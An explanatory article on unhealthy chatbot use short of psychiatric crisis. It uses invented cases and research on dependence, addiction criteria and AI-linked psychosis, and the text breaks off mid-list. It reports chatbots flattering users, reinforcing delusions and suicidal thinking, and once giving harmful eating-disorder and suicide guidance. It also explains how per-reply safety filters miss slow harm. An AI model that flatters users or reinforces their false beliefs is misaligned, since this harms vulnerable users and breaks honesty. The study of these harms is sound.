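# Unhealthy chatbot use short of a psychiatric crisis

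## What is unhealthy chatbot use short of a crisis?

Using a chatbot, a conversational AI program, is unhealthy when it harms a person's life or when the person cannot control their use. It can do real damage without leading to a psychiatric crisis, meaning psychosis, mania, or suicidal thinking that needs urgent care. The example of an invented man at three points in a year shows what unhealthy use covers.

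Colin is thirty-one and works for a land surveying firm. In March he uses a chatbot every day. It drafts his emails, explains his mortgage offer and tests his Spanish. After a bad afternoon with his manager, he types the whole story into it and feels better. He sleeps well and plays football on Thursdays.

By September he is typing to the chatbot until three in the morning. He has quit football and stopped answering the friends he played with, and he is late for work most days. He has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it by the following evening. He knows the chatbot is software and doesn't miss him, and he wishes he could leave it alone.

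In January he has hardly slept for five nights and believes the chatbot is sending him coded warnings about his neighbours, so he needs to see a doctor that day.

Colin's chatbot use in September is unhealthy but short of a crisis. He spends more hours with the chatbot than he did in March, but that would matter little if he still slept, worked and saw people, and could stop when he chose. His grasp of reality is intact and he is in no immediate danger, which is no longer true in January. March, September and January are not stages of one illness. Someone could live as Colin does in September for years, or recover within a fortnight, and a crisis can happen to someone who never had a run of late nights.

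### What the products are

Today's chatbots are programs that hold open-ended conversations. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) traces the idea to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what the user typed. ELIZA used only scripts and pattern matching, but people still felt that it understood them, and some asked for time alone with it.

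Companies sell two main kinds of chatbot. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are for many tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character; Replika is advertised on its website as "Always on your side." But people sometimes form a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot unintentionally, while using it to get work done, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Very few of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used chatbots for companionship, yet the study still found possible emotional effects by asking, for example, whether they felt uneasy or upset when they could not use one.

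Memory is one of several features that make a chatbot easier to lean on than a search engine. Many chatbots store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so the user doesn't have to start from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model behind ChatGPT, described this as useful but warned that it "creates the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’*). Memory has also sometimes worked badly. Smith and colleagues describe Replika users who had to keep reminding the app of their names.

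A persona is a fixed character that the company or the user writes for the chatbot, with a name, a manner and often a life story. Some users come to expect the chatbot to act as that character would. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for research. When one user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, it replied with a question about the user's name, and the user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once".

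A chatbot is also available at any hour, for as long as the user keeps typing, though some companies charge for longer conversations. A friend has to sleep, and may get bored or be having a bad week too. Smith and colleagues emphasize that the user has to give little in return, and so feels supported without practicing compromise or sacrifice, and may pick up bad habits that a human partner would have resisted.

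In training on human feedback, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Since people tend to like praise and agreement, this training can reward those as well as helpfulness.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. A minor example is praising a dull poem. In a more serious case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of its sycophancy, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation.

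### Frequent use, reliance, dependence, compulsion and lost skill

Discussions of the subject often run five different things together, and Colin's year contains most of them.

Frequent chatbot use is not necessarily unhealthy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, does not count it as dependency when someone sends a hundred messages about a complex task or asks about every part of life, provided they still function independently. Nor does it count preferring the chatbot to other sources of help, as long as those sources remain available. Time spent is also a poor guide to how users describe their own behaviour. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults' reports of their behaviour did not match measures of dependence based on hours of use.

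Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage one's mood, as Colin did in March after the row with his manager. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider it a problem in itself, and say that affection for a chatbot can be meaningful without harming the user. *Who's in Charge?* likewise rates calling the chatbot "buddy" on a separate scale for attachment, and does not treat the word as a sign of dependency.

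Emotional dependence is emotional reliance that has become exclusive, hard to interrupt, or harmful to other relationships. Nguyen and colleagues call roughly this "emotional overreliance" and explain why it is hard to say where it begins. When people use an AI system to make decisions, researchers can test for overreliance by checking whether they followed the system when it was wrong. That test doesn't work for comfort, because comfort has no wrong answer. A threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much, so Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy.

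They also distinguish the behaviour from its consequences. Of 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance, while 10.5% contained visible harm from the relationship with the chatbot. Sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion made up over 60% of the instances of these behaviours. Plenty of people in good health do both, so the 63.2% figure is not a rate of dependence. Claims that the chatbot alone could meet the user's needs, which are much closer to dependence, appeared in five conversations.

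Compulsive use is use that continues even though the person has tried to cut down or wants to stop. Colin's deleting and reinstalling the app is the plainest sign. Compulsive use need not involve feelings for the chatbot. A man might be unable to stop asking it to improve his business plan, for example. Transcripts are a poor place to look for compulsive use, because a person who deletes and reinstalls an app does so outside the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues found only one instance of compulsive return in their whole collection, and their coders agreed less about that behaviour than about any other they could assess.

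Cognitive over-reliance means leaving one's thinking or decisions to a chatbot to the point of losing skill or confidence. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of ways that interactions between people and AI systems go wrong, distinguishes it from emotional dependency, in which people give up support they once sought from others rather than judgement they once exercised. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after they began working with AI support. The tool was a diagnostic aid, so the result is evidence that skills can fade this way, but it provides little evidence of how fast this happens to chatbot users.

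Losing a skill is also different from accepting a bad answer, which a person can do once without becoming less capable. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) points out that much of the research on "reliance" has examined how people follow incorrect recommendations when checking them takes effort.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the emotional and cognitive kinds of unhealthy use. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening whether she is "overthinking" something her boyfriend said. Nguyen and colleagues count this sort of deference among the behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance. *Who's in Charge?* classes requests for reassurance or permission as handing over a judgement, not as dependency. Either choice is defensible, but the two schemes would give different counts from the same conversations.

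Inconsistent terms make unhealthy chatbot use harder to define. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" only for reliance it considers worrying. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which is about software engineers, uses "dependence" in a mild sense, for functional and repeated use that may weaken independent thinking over time, and keeps "addiction" for compulsive use despite harm. Researchers disagree on whether any chatbot use is a behavioural addiction, which is a disorder of lost control over an activity with lasting harm to daily functioning.

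### How the concern arose

Concern about unhealthy chatbot use predates ChatGPT. In 2020, Replika, a companion chatbot, was among the products that outside developers were building on OpenAI's language model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that use of Replika boomed during the pandemic and that many users fell in love with their companions. Then Replika began charging for erotic messages, and that change alone was enough to distress users. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled them writing on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Some of these people were plainly unwell already, so the episode doesn't only show problems short of a crisis.

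Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the technology. Krueger and some others thought it was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content".

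That did not settle the disagreement about adults' freedom, and a ban on erotic material does not help people who depend on a chatbot's ordinary conversation. In 2025, Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Krueger was speaking in hindsight, but the memos and Slack messages date from the time.

OpenAI then met the same problem in its own general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2024, outside testers who tried a humanlike voice for the chatbot told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That August, the GPT-4o system card listed "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance" among the model's risks, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot*. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on these risks, which OpenAI summarised in *Early methods for studying affective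 use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It already tested for suicide and self-harm, and it also added a test for other mental health emergencies. It described the worrying pattern of reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. That is close to Colin's situation in September, and a person can fit the description without having delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, lists one test for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and a separate test for isolated delusions, psychosis and mania.

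OpenAI's emotional reliance test measures the chatbot's conduct. A language model grades ChatGPT's replies to difficult conversations, and the score is the share of replies that stay within OpenAI's policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, and the October version scored 0.976. Some of the increase comes from OpenAI choosing cases that its existing models were handling badly. Even if every reply passed, the number of dependent users could still rise.

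A harder objection is that dependence builds up slowly. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a single supportive reply may be appropriate, while a long run of replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people may not be, and that tests of single replies miss the difference. OpenAI has partly addressed this. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a newer test that uses a long conversation with a simulated user who tries to draw out bad replies, and counts every message from the model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.985 on it, GPT-5.5 scored 0.915, and the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.953, so newer models have not been reliably better. Even a long simulated conversation is much shorter than six months of late-night use. Most evaluations of AI and mental health have also focused on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledged in September.

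In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues discuss emotional dependence under risks to human autonomy, in the same chapter as fading skills. They call the evidence on the psychological effects of companion chatbots early and mixed. They define dependence as a severe state involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Their first evidence that some users are in this state is OpenAI's estimate of how many show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT, but a person can be very attached to a chatbot without craving it, submitting to it or deceiving themselves about it.

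## When does heavy use become unhealthy?

Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish heavy use from unhealthy use. Most would lead to the same conclusion about a man who lost his job because of late-night chats, but they lead to different conclusions in less clear cases. Two invented people, Ruth and Owen, illustrate the differences.

Ruth is thirty-eight and writes payroll software. She keeps a chatbot open beside her code for eight hours a day and likes finding new uses for it. When the service goes down, she gets irritable. She checks the code it writes before using it, and at half past five she shuts her laptop and goes to choir.

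Owen is twenty and studies chemistry. Every night from midnight until one he talks to a character on a companion app, mostly because he feels low and it helps. The sessions have never got longer. He first decided to stop in November and has made the same decision most weeks since. One night he gave his phone to a flatmate, but by twenty past twelve he was knocking on the flatmate's door to get it back. He is tired in the mornings and ashamed of himself, but he is passing his course and still sees his friends.

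Almost anyone who knew them both would worry about Owen and not about Ruth. A test that disagrees needs a good reason.

### Hours of use

Counting hours is easy, but it makes Ruth's use look less healthy than Owen's, when the opposite is true. Any daily limit low enough to flag Owen would also flag Ruth and most people who use a chatbot at work.

Serious problems can also occur with modest daily use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review of the research, describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on one idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, which a three-hour limit would have classed as healthy, but his sleep and work suffered and he reported considerable stress. He was infatuated with the idol as well as absorbed in the chatbot, so the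 time he spent chatting can't explain all of his problems.

When researchers tested a questionnaire on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, those who spent longer on ChatGPT tended to score higher for problematic use, so long hours are a fair reason to ask someone more questions. But hours don't show why someone uses a chatbot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that people with similar amounts of use can be enjoying it casually, getting a bit of extra reassurance, or relying on it as a central way to handle distress.

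### Criteria borrowed from other addictions

In 2005 the British psychologist Mark Griffiths argued that every addiction, whether to a drug or to an activity, shares six components. Researchers who study chatbots have often used them.

| Component | Meaning | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | Yes, in working hours | Yes, he thinks about it in lectures |
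| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | A little, when she is stuck | Yes |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Arguably, since her use keeps growing | No |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when they can't do it | Mildly | Yes |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with others, with other activities or within the person | No | Yes, with himself |
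| Relapse | The person goes back to it after trying to stop | No, she has never tried | Yes |

Ruth can meet four of the six components by being good at her job. Owen meets five, but Griffiths counted an activity as an addiction only if it met all six, so Owen doesn't qualify because his hour of use never got longer. That seems a poor reason to exclude him. Tolerance makes sense as a criterion for alcohol, because the body adapts to the dose, but Ruth's use has grown because chatbots have become useful for more of her tasks. Conflict and relapse are the components that Owen meets and Ruth doesn't.

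The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, includes a diagnosis of gaming disorder that relies much less on such symptoms. A person with the disorder has lost control over their gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment and normally last at least twelve months. The diagnosis doesn't require a minimum number of hours, tolerance or withdrawal.

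If "chatbot use" replaces "gaming", Ruth has none of the three features. Owen is a harder case. He has plainly lost control, and he continues although he is tired and ashamed, but the chatbot hasn't taken priority over his friends or his degree. A clinician might reasonably decline to diagnose him, or ask him to come back in the autumn. If he started missing laboratory classes, the clinician might diagnose him even if he still used the chatbot for the same hour. Whether or not he has a disorder, his use is unhealthy because he can't control it.

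No diagnostic manual lists chatbot addiction as a disorder. As Vasiliu notes, ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study.

Vasiliu suggests four features that clinicians could look for in the meantime: loss of control, functional impairment (damage to study, work or social life), reliance on the chatbot to manage mood or distress, and persistence despite knowing the negative consequences. "Several" should be present, which is vague, but Owen has at least three and Ruth has none. The review's pyramid of problematic use, dependence and addiction, in which each level includes the one below, works less well. Vasiliu defines dependence as frequent use and a felt need, without necessarily any loss of control or clear impairment,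 which describes Ruth. But because the pyramid puts dependence above problematic use, Ruth would also have to meet the definition of problematic use, which requires impairment or distress, and she has neither.

*How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter definition. A repeated behaviour is an addiction only if it persists over a significant period and causes harm or distress serious enough to impair the person's functioning. Under this definition, a behaviour doesn't count if another disorder explains it better, if the person willingly chose a harmful activity (as some athletes do), if it is a period of intense involvement that causes no significant impairment or distress, or if it is a way of coping.

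The third exclusion applies to Ruth. The last applies to Owen, who talks to the character because he feels low, but the proposals contradict each other on cases like his. Vasiliu lists using a chatbot to cope with distress as one of four signs of a problem, and Griffiths includes mood modification among his six. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues treat the same behavior as a reason to rule out addiction.

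There is a good argument for the exclusion. If Owen is depressed, a doctor who treats him for chatbot addiction is treating the wrong thing, and the midnight hour might disappear by itself once his mood lifts. Vasiliu also says that problematic use may be a poor way of coping rather than a primary addictive disorder. But many alcoholics began drinking to cope, so starting that way doesn't rule out addiction. A habit can also outlast the trouble that started it. To tell coping from addiction, someone would have to follow Owen long enough to see whether he still can't stop when he no longer feels low.

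### A threshold based on the kind of reliance

The addiction criteria were all developed for other activities. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which was designed for companion chatbots. Its central test is whether reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy.

To apply the test to real conversations, Nguyen and colleagues drew on 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours that a reader could recognise in the text. These behaviours include claiming that only the chatbot can meet one's needs and letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. From a separate search, which retained 69 papers, they listed 35 kinds of harm. Because the two lists were separate, they could check whether the behaviours and harms occurred together instead of assuming it.

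The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who had sent only screenshots, then removed conversations that were purely role-play, since the emotions a user writes for a character may not be their own. That left 114 conversations from 110 adults. Three to five people coded each conversation, and Nguyen and colleagues kept a label if most of the coders agreed on it.

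At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), which is less alarming than it sounds because most of the behaviours were mild and heavy reliance was concentrated in a few people. Those 72 conversations typically had four messages showing any of the behaviours. Across the whole collection, 9.8% of users' messages showed one, and five conversations contained 60.7% of those messages.

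The figure for visible harm, 12 conversations or 10.5%, also needs careful interpretation. The most common harm was negative emotion, which appeared in eight conversations, and some of it had little to do with the chatbot behaving badly. One woman wrote that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford a therapist, after the chatbot had sensibly encouraged her to see one. The coders counted "dependency" as a harm and found it in six conversations, but emotional dependence on the chatbot is also one of the 14 reliance behaviours. Some of the overlap between reliance and harm therefore comes from how Nguyen and colleagues defined their lists.

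However, the study could easily have missed harm. Lost sleep or a failed exam shows up in a transcript only if the user mentions it. Many of the records were also very short. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable timestamps, half had a history spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show someone drifting away from their friends. The donors were also volunteers, and people with the most worrying conversations may have kept them private. Harm was visible in 10.5% of these conversations, but the share of companion users who come to harm could be higher or lower.

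Ruth is below the threshold because she doesn't use her chatbot for comfort. If she came to distrust her own judgement as a programmer, that would be cognitive over-reliance, which this taxonomy wasn't designed to cover. Owen is above the threshold because his use is compulsive, although someone reading his chats would see only a student telling an imaginary friend about his day.

Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically. The models detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one set-up, but always missed compulsive return to the chatbot and statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people. Those two behaviours are central to the definition, but they were also the rarest, so there were few examples to detect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that patterns of use over time and users' own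 reports would capture compulsive use better than text does.

Exclusivity raises a different objection. A housebound widow may have a chatbot as her only confidant mostly because nobody visits. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling this overreliance assumes a view of how people ought to find support, and that the label may disproportionately affect people with few alternatives. Exclusivity still matters in practice because companies change and close their products. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The widow has more to lose from such a closure than someone with a sister to ring, so relying only on the chatbot is a risk to her even while it does her good.

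### The case against the word "addiction"

Some researchers think the borrowed criteria have already done damage. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them suddenly, and that "ChatGPT addiction" looks like another. By early 2025 researchers had already published at least four scales for measuring it, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. Billieux also co-wrote the 2017 proposal for stricter criteria, and this paper sets a similar standard. Researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before they call a behaviour addictive. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found that existing work on chatbots lacked that evidence. They worry that the label will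 lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of tools that help many people.

The strongest part of this case is that the reasoning behind some questionnaires is circular. If researchers write a questionnaire by taking the symptoms of addiction and inserting the word "chatbot", a high score can't show that the symptoms add up to an addiction, because the researchers assumed that from the start. Vasiliu, who is more open to the idea of problematic use, makes the same complaint. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) adds that some of these scales may mix up emotional and functional dependence, which would put Owen and Ruth in one group. Loscalzo, writing in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, lists chatbot dependence with "milk tea addiction" and problematic watching of videos of people eating large amounts of food, as examples of a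 trend that could damage the credibility of research on behavioural addiction.

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) put such questions to software professionals who, like Ruth, use AI for work. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, they asked 119 people in 17 countries how often they had various experiences with language models. Ten of the questions came from the literature on addiction, and on most of those ten, more than half of the respondents chose "often" or "very often". They frequently spent more time with the tools than they had intended, felt restless without them, and planned to rely on them less but failed to follow through.

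De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the engineers' use was habitual rather than compulsive, although these answers would suggest widespread addiction if scored as a test for it. They also asked the engineers to imagine arriving at work one day without access to the tools, and to describe in their own words what would happen. Forty-five said the work would be slower or take more effort. Thirty-five said it would make little or no difference, and one planned to switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only a few mentioned an emotional reaction, such as finding it annoying. In their abstract, the researchers describe reports of addiction-related behaviour as "less common".

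That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred the lack of impairment from free-text answers about an imaginary day, even though one of the ten questions asked directly whether heavy use had harmed the person's work. A smoker asked to picture one day without cigarettes might also expect to manage. It's also hard to dismiss the answers of people who often plan to cut down and can't. Some may be unable to because their employer expects them to use AI, not because they crave it. Others may have ticked "often" too freely, since the researchers hadn't validated the questions statistically. But some may have a problem. The survey is good evidence that addiction questions can make ordinary professional use look like a disorder, but much weaker evidence that none of the 119 had lost control.

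In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined what studies of bonds with robots and chatbots had measured. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they reviewed 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that none established either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement and reject the idea of a single path from warm feelings to a clinical disorder.

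Much of their argument is about using words precisely. In attachment theory, a bond has four functions. A person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when upset, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and feels distress when they are apart. Owen shows all of these except the third. It's doubtful that his midnight character makes him any bolder during the day, so even his bond may not be attachment in the full sense. Dolan lists the signs of problematic use as losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real-world harm. These signs are very close to the gaming disorder pattern.

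The review has weaknesses that limit its conclusions. The records of the original database search were lost, so the team checked each source against published records, dropped two, and added one they had overlooked. They don't present the final 12 as exhaustive. The review covered work from 2010 to 2025 and categorized robots and scripted chatbots separately from today's systems, so the 12 studies were spread across several quite different technologies. With so little evidence, it is fair to say that nobody has shown that this is an addiction, but chatbot addiction may still exist.

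### Lost control in users' own words

The researchers on the other side start from people who say they can't stop. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments about being hooked from 14 discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. They compared many of the posts with Griffiths's six components of addiction, and the most common signs included salience and conflict. Users described anxiety when they tried to stop, and strain on their work and studies. One user, quoted in The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

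These posts can't show how common the problem is, because people who feel fine about their chatbot use have little reason to write about being addicted. But they do offer some evidence that the problem exists, which seems to weaken the critics' position. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for evidence of impaired control, and someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app can reliably report those failed attempts to stop without a validated scale. The accounts are less reliable on consequences, since a student who blames a chatbot for bad marks might have got them anyway. They also can't rule out that the person is depressed and uses the chatbot to cope, which is the first explanation to consider under the 2017 proposal.

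The evidence of withdrawal is harder to interpret. When Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023, many users responded with grief and anger. Vasiliu likens these reactions to withdrawal. But distress at separation is also one of the four marks of attachment, and people feel it about friends and dogs without being addicted to them. Another chatbot might relieve a user in withdrawal, but a grieving user wants one particular companion back. Researchers can't always tell from a complaint which of these a user is experiencing, and some users may simply have been angry that the product had got worse.

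A few psychiatrists would adopt the addiction framework now. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that chatbot use can fit it even though no drug acts on the body, although their main concern is psychosis. Allen Frances, who led the work on an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual, is more cautious about diagnosis. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he called it "far too early" to consider adding chatbot addiction to the manuals, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and there were very few systematic studies. But he had no doubt that chatbots sometimes induce compulsive use that damages people's lives, especially among the young and the vulnerable. He wrote that clinicians should already be asking about chatbots when a patient develops new symptoms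 or gets worse.

Those two views are compatible, because a doctor can take Owen's failed attempts to stop seriously, and ask what else is wrong, without first deciding whether he has an addiction. Frances's bleaker claims are harder to accept. The same article says that chatbot dependence is "probably lifelong and difficult to cure", but there are too few systematic studies to support that, and the man with five virtual lovers gradually improved over ten days after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters and leave out the love stories.

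## How does it differ from delusion, psychosis and suicidal crisis?

Colin could have waited a fortnight to see a doctor in September, but by January he couldn't safely have waited until the next day. He was already up until three in September, when he still knew what was real, so the hours he spent typing don't explain the difference.

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that doctors recognise psychosis by any one of four kinds of symptom: delusions (false beliefs that the person can't doubt), hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, in which someone may talk without stopping, spend their savings on a scheme and hardly sleep. In a suicidal crisis, a person is thinking about ending their life and may act soon.

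| | Unhealthy use | Delusion or psychosis | Mania | Suicidal crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality | Intact | Lost, at least on one subject | Distorted, sometimes lost | Often intact |
| Urgency | Weeks | Same day | Same day | Immediate |
| What one message reveals | Usually very little | Often an odd belief, but not how firmly the person holds it | Sometimes a grand plan or racing thoughts | The danger, if the person mentions it |
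| Who notices | Often the person | Usually other people | Usually other people | Sometimes nobody |
| Suitable response | Cutting down, and help with whatever lies behind the use | Psychiatric assessment, often medication | Psychiatric assessment, medication and sleep | Crisis line or emergency care, and company until help comes |

Someone can be in touch with reality and still be in danger. If Owen told the character he talks to at midnight that he wanted to die, he would need help that night, even though he knows the character is fictional. OpenAI also gives separate weekly estimates for psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance.

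Love for a chatbot is harder to classify. A woman might call her Replika her husband and cry when an update changes how it talks, but explain that it's a program if a friend asks. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that people can have intense romantic attachments to chatbots without losing touch with the reality they share with others. They point out that nobody diagnoses a viewer who mourns a film character, and that companies design chatbots to produce attachment. The woman would be deluded if she became certain that a man was secretly writing the messages and no explanation could make her doubt it. Nielsen and Osler also worry that using the word "psychosis" loosely will stop people from asking for help. Colin might tell a doctor about his late nights, but perhaps not if he expected the doctor to call him psychotic.

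Someone with a fixed delusion usually can't see that anything is wrong, so a relative or colleague may have to act. Girgis advises them to look for too much time with a chatbot and for trouble in relationships at work or school. Those are also signs of unhealthy use short of a crisis, so anyone who notices them still has to ask what the person believes about the chatbot and whether they have thought about suicide.

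### Why a check on one reply can miss slow harm

If a user writes that he plans to kill himself tonight and the chatbot wishes him luck, a company program that checks each exchange for danger would have enough evidence to flag that exchange on its own.

At about 2 a.m., Colin tells the chatbot he can't sleep and asks about Roman roads. It gives him a friendly, accurate answer and offers to tell him about bridges. Nothing is wrong with this reply, or with almost any of the replies he has had on similar nights. The harm is in the lost sleep and neglected friends, which don't appear in any single reply, so he could lose his job even if every reply were acceptable.

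*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in existing safeguards. Filters on released chatbots screen for overt danger, such as explicit talk of suicide, and are much less sensitive to a belief that strengthens slightly with each exchange. A company would have to look across many conversations to find someone like Colin.

Single messages are an imperfect guide to crises too. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had two raters with clinical training read individual messages from simulated users without the rest of the conversation. The raters' judgements matched the level of distress the researchers had intended fairly closely, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the figure for delusion was only 0.57. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes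 a test in which chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when simulated users hinted at them than when users stated them openly.

### Is a crisis just a more severe case?

One view is that unhealthy use and crisis lie on a continuum of severity. Girgis comes closest to arguing for this in his account of belief. He says people hold unusual ideas with anywhere from 1% to 100% conviction, and only 100% conviction counts as a delusion. A chatbot that reinforces an idea might raise someone's conviction from 20% to 30%, or from 99% to 100%. Girgis considers the process reversible below 100%, and says that spending less time on the chatbot should then be adequate. He says it is irreversible at 100%, although medication can control the symptoms.

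Nielsen and Osler consider psychosis a different kind of state. A psychotic person is estranged from the world others share and can no longer step outside their own view of it. By contrast, when an anxiety disorder gets much worse, the person worries more and sleeps less, but usually still recognises the worry as part of the illness. Nielsen and Osler accept that psychosis sometimes begins with a gradual rise in conviction, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe its early stages.

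Even if Girgis is right about belief, his scale doesn't measure dependence. Owen could become twice as dependent without suspecting that his character is alive. Another man might use a chatbot for ten minutes a week and be certain that God speaks through it. The scale doesn't cover suicidal crisis either, since that doesn't require a false belief. Girgis groups suicide with AI psychosis because he thinks a chatbot can reinforce suicidal thoughts the same way it reinforces strange ideas, but two problems can share a mechanism without being stages of one condition.

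### Does dependence lead to crisis?

The pathway view is a weaker claim, that dependence raises the risk of a crisis without being a mild form of one.

Treuer and Incze describe a patient whose history fits this view. She was a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She had a two-year-old who was often ill, a demanding job to return to and a husband she found distant. She began to discuss the marriage with a chatbot, and over several months her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. Her mood improved at first, but she talked to her husband less, withdrew from other people and slept badly. The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she began to think he was writing them. That belief became fixed, and she went on to fear surveillance and to feel that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

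Her doctors gave her antipsychotic medication and psychotherapy, explained how AI works, and helped her to sleep and cut down her chatbot use. Her symptoms faded over the following weeks. Girgis's term "irreversible" therefore doesn't fit every case, although this patient may still be vulnerable to a relapse. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the publicised cases were a type of psychosis that starts suddenly and clears up within days or weeks.

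Lost sleep and isolation are the most plausible links in this pathway, because neither depends on anything specific to chatbots. Treuer and Incze note that isolation is a long-recognised risk factor for psychosis and that sleep loss makes it harder to revise a mistaken belief. Colin already had both problems in September.

Dohnány and colleagues propose a further link, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. It works roughly like this:

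1. The chatbot starts out inclined to agree, because its training on people's ratings rewarded agreement.
2. A woman tells the chatbot that her colleagues went to lunch without her and must be plotting something. It tells her to trust her instincts.
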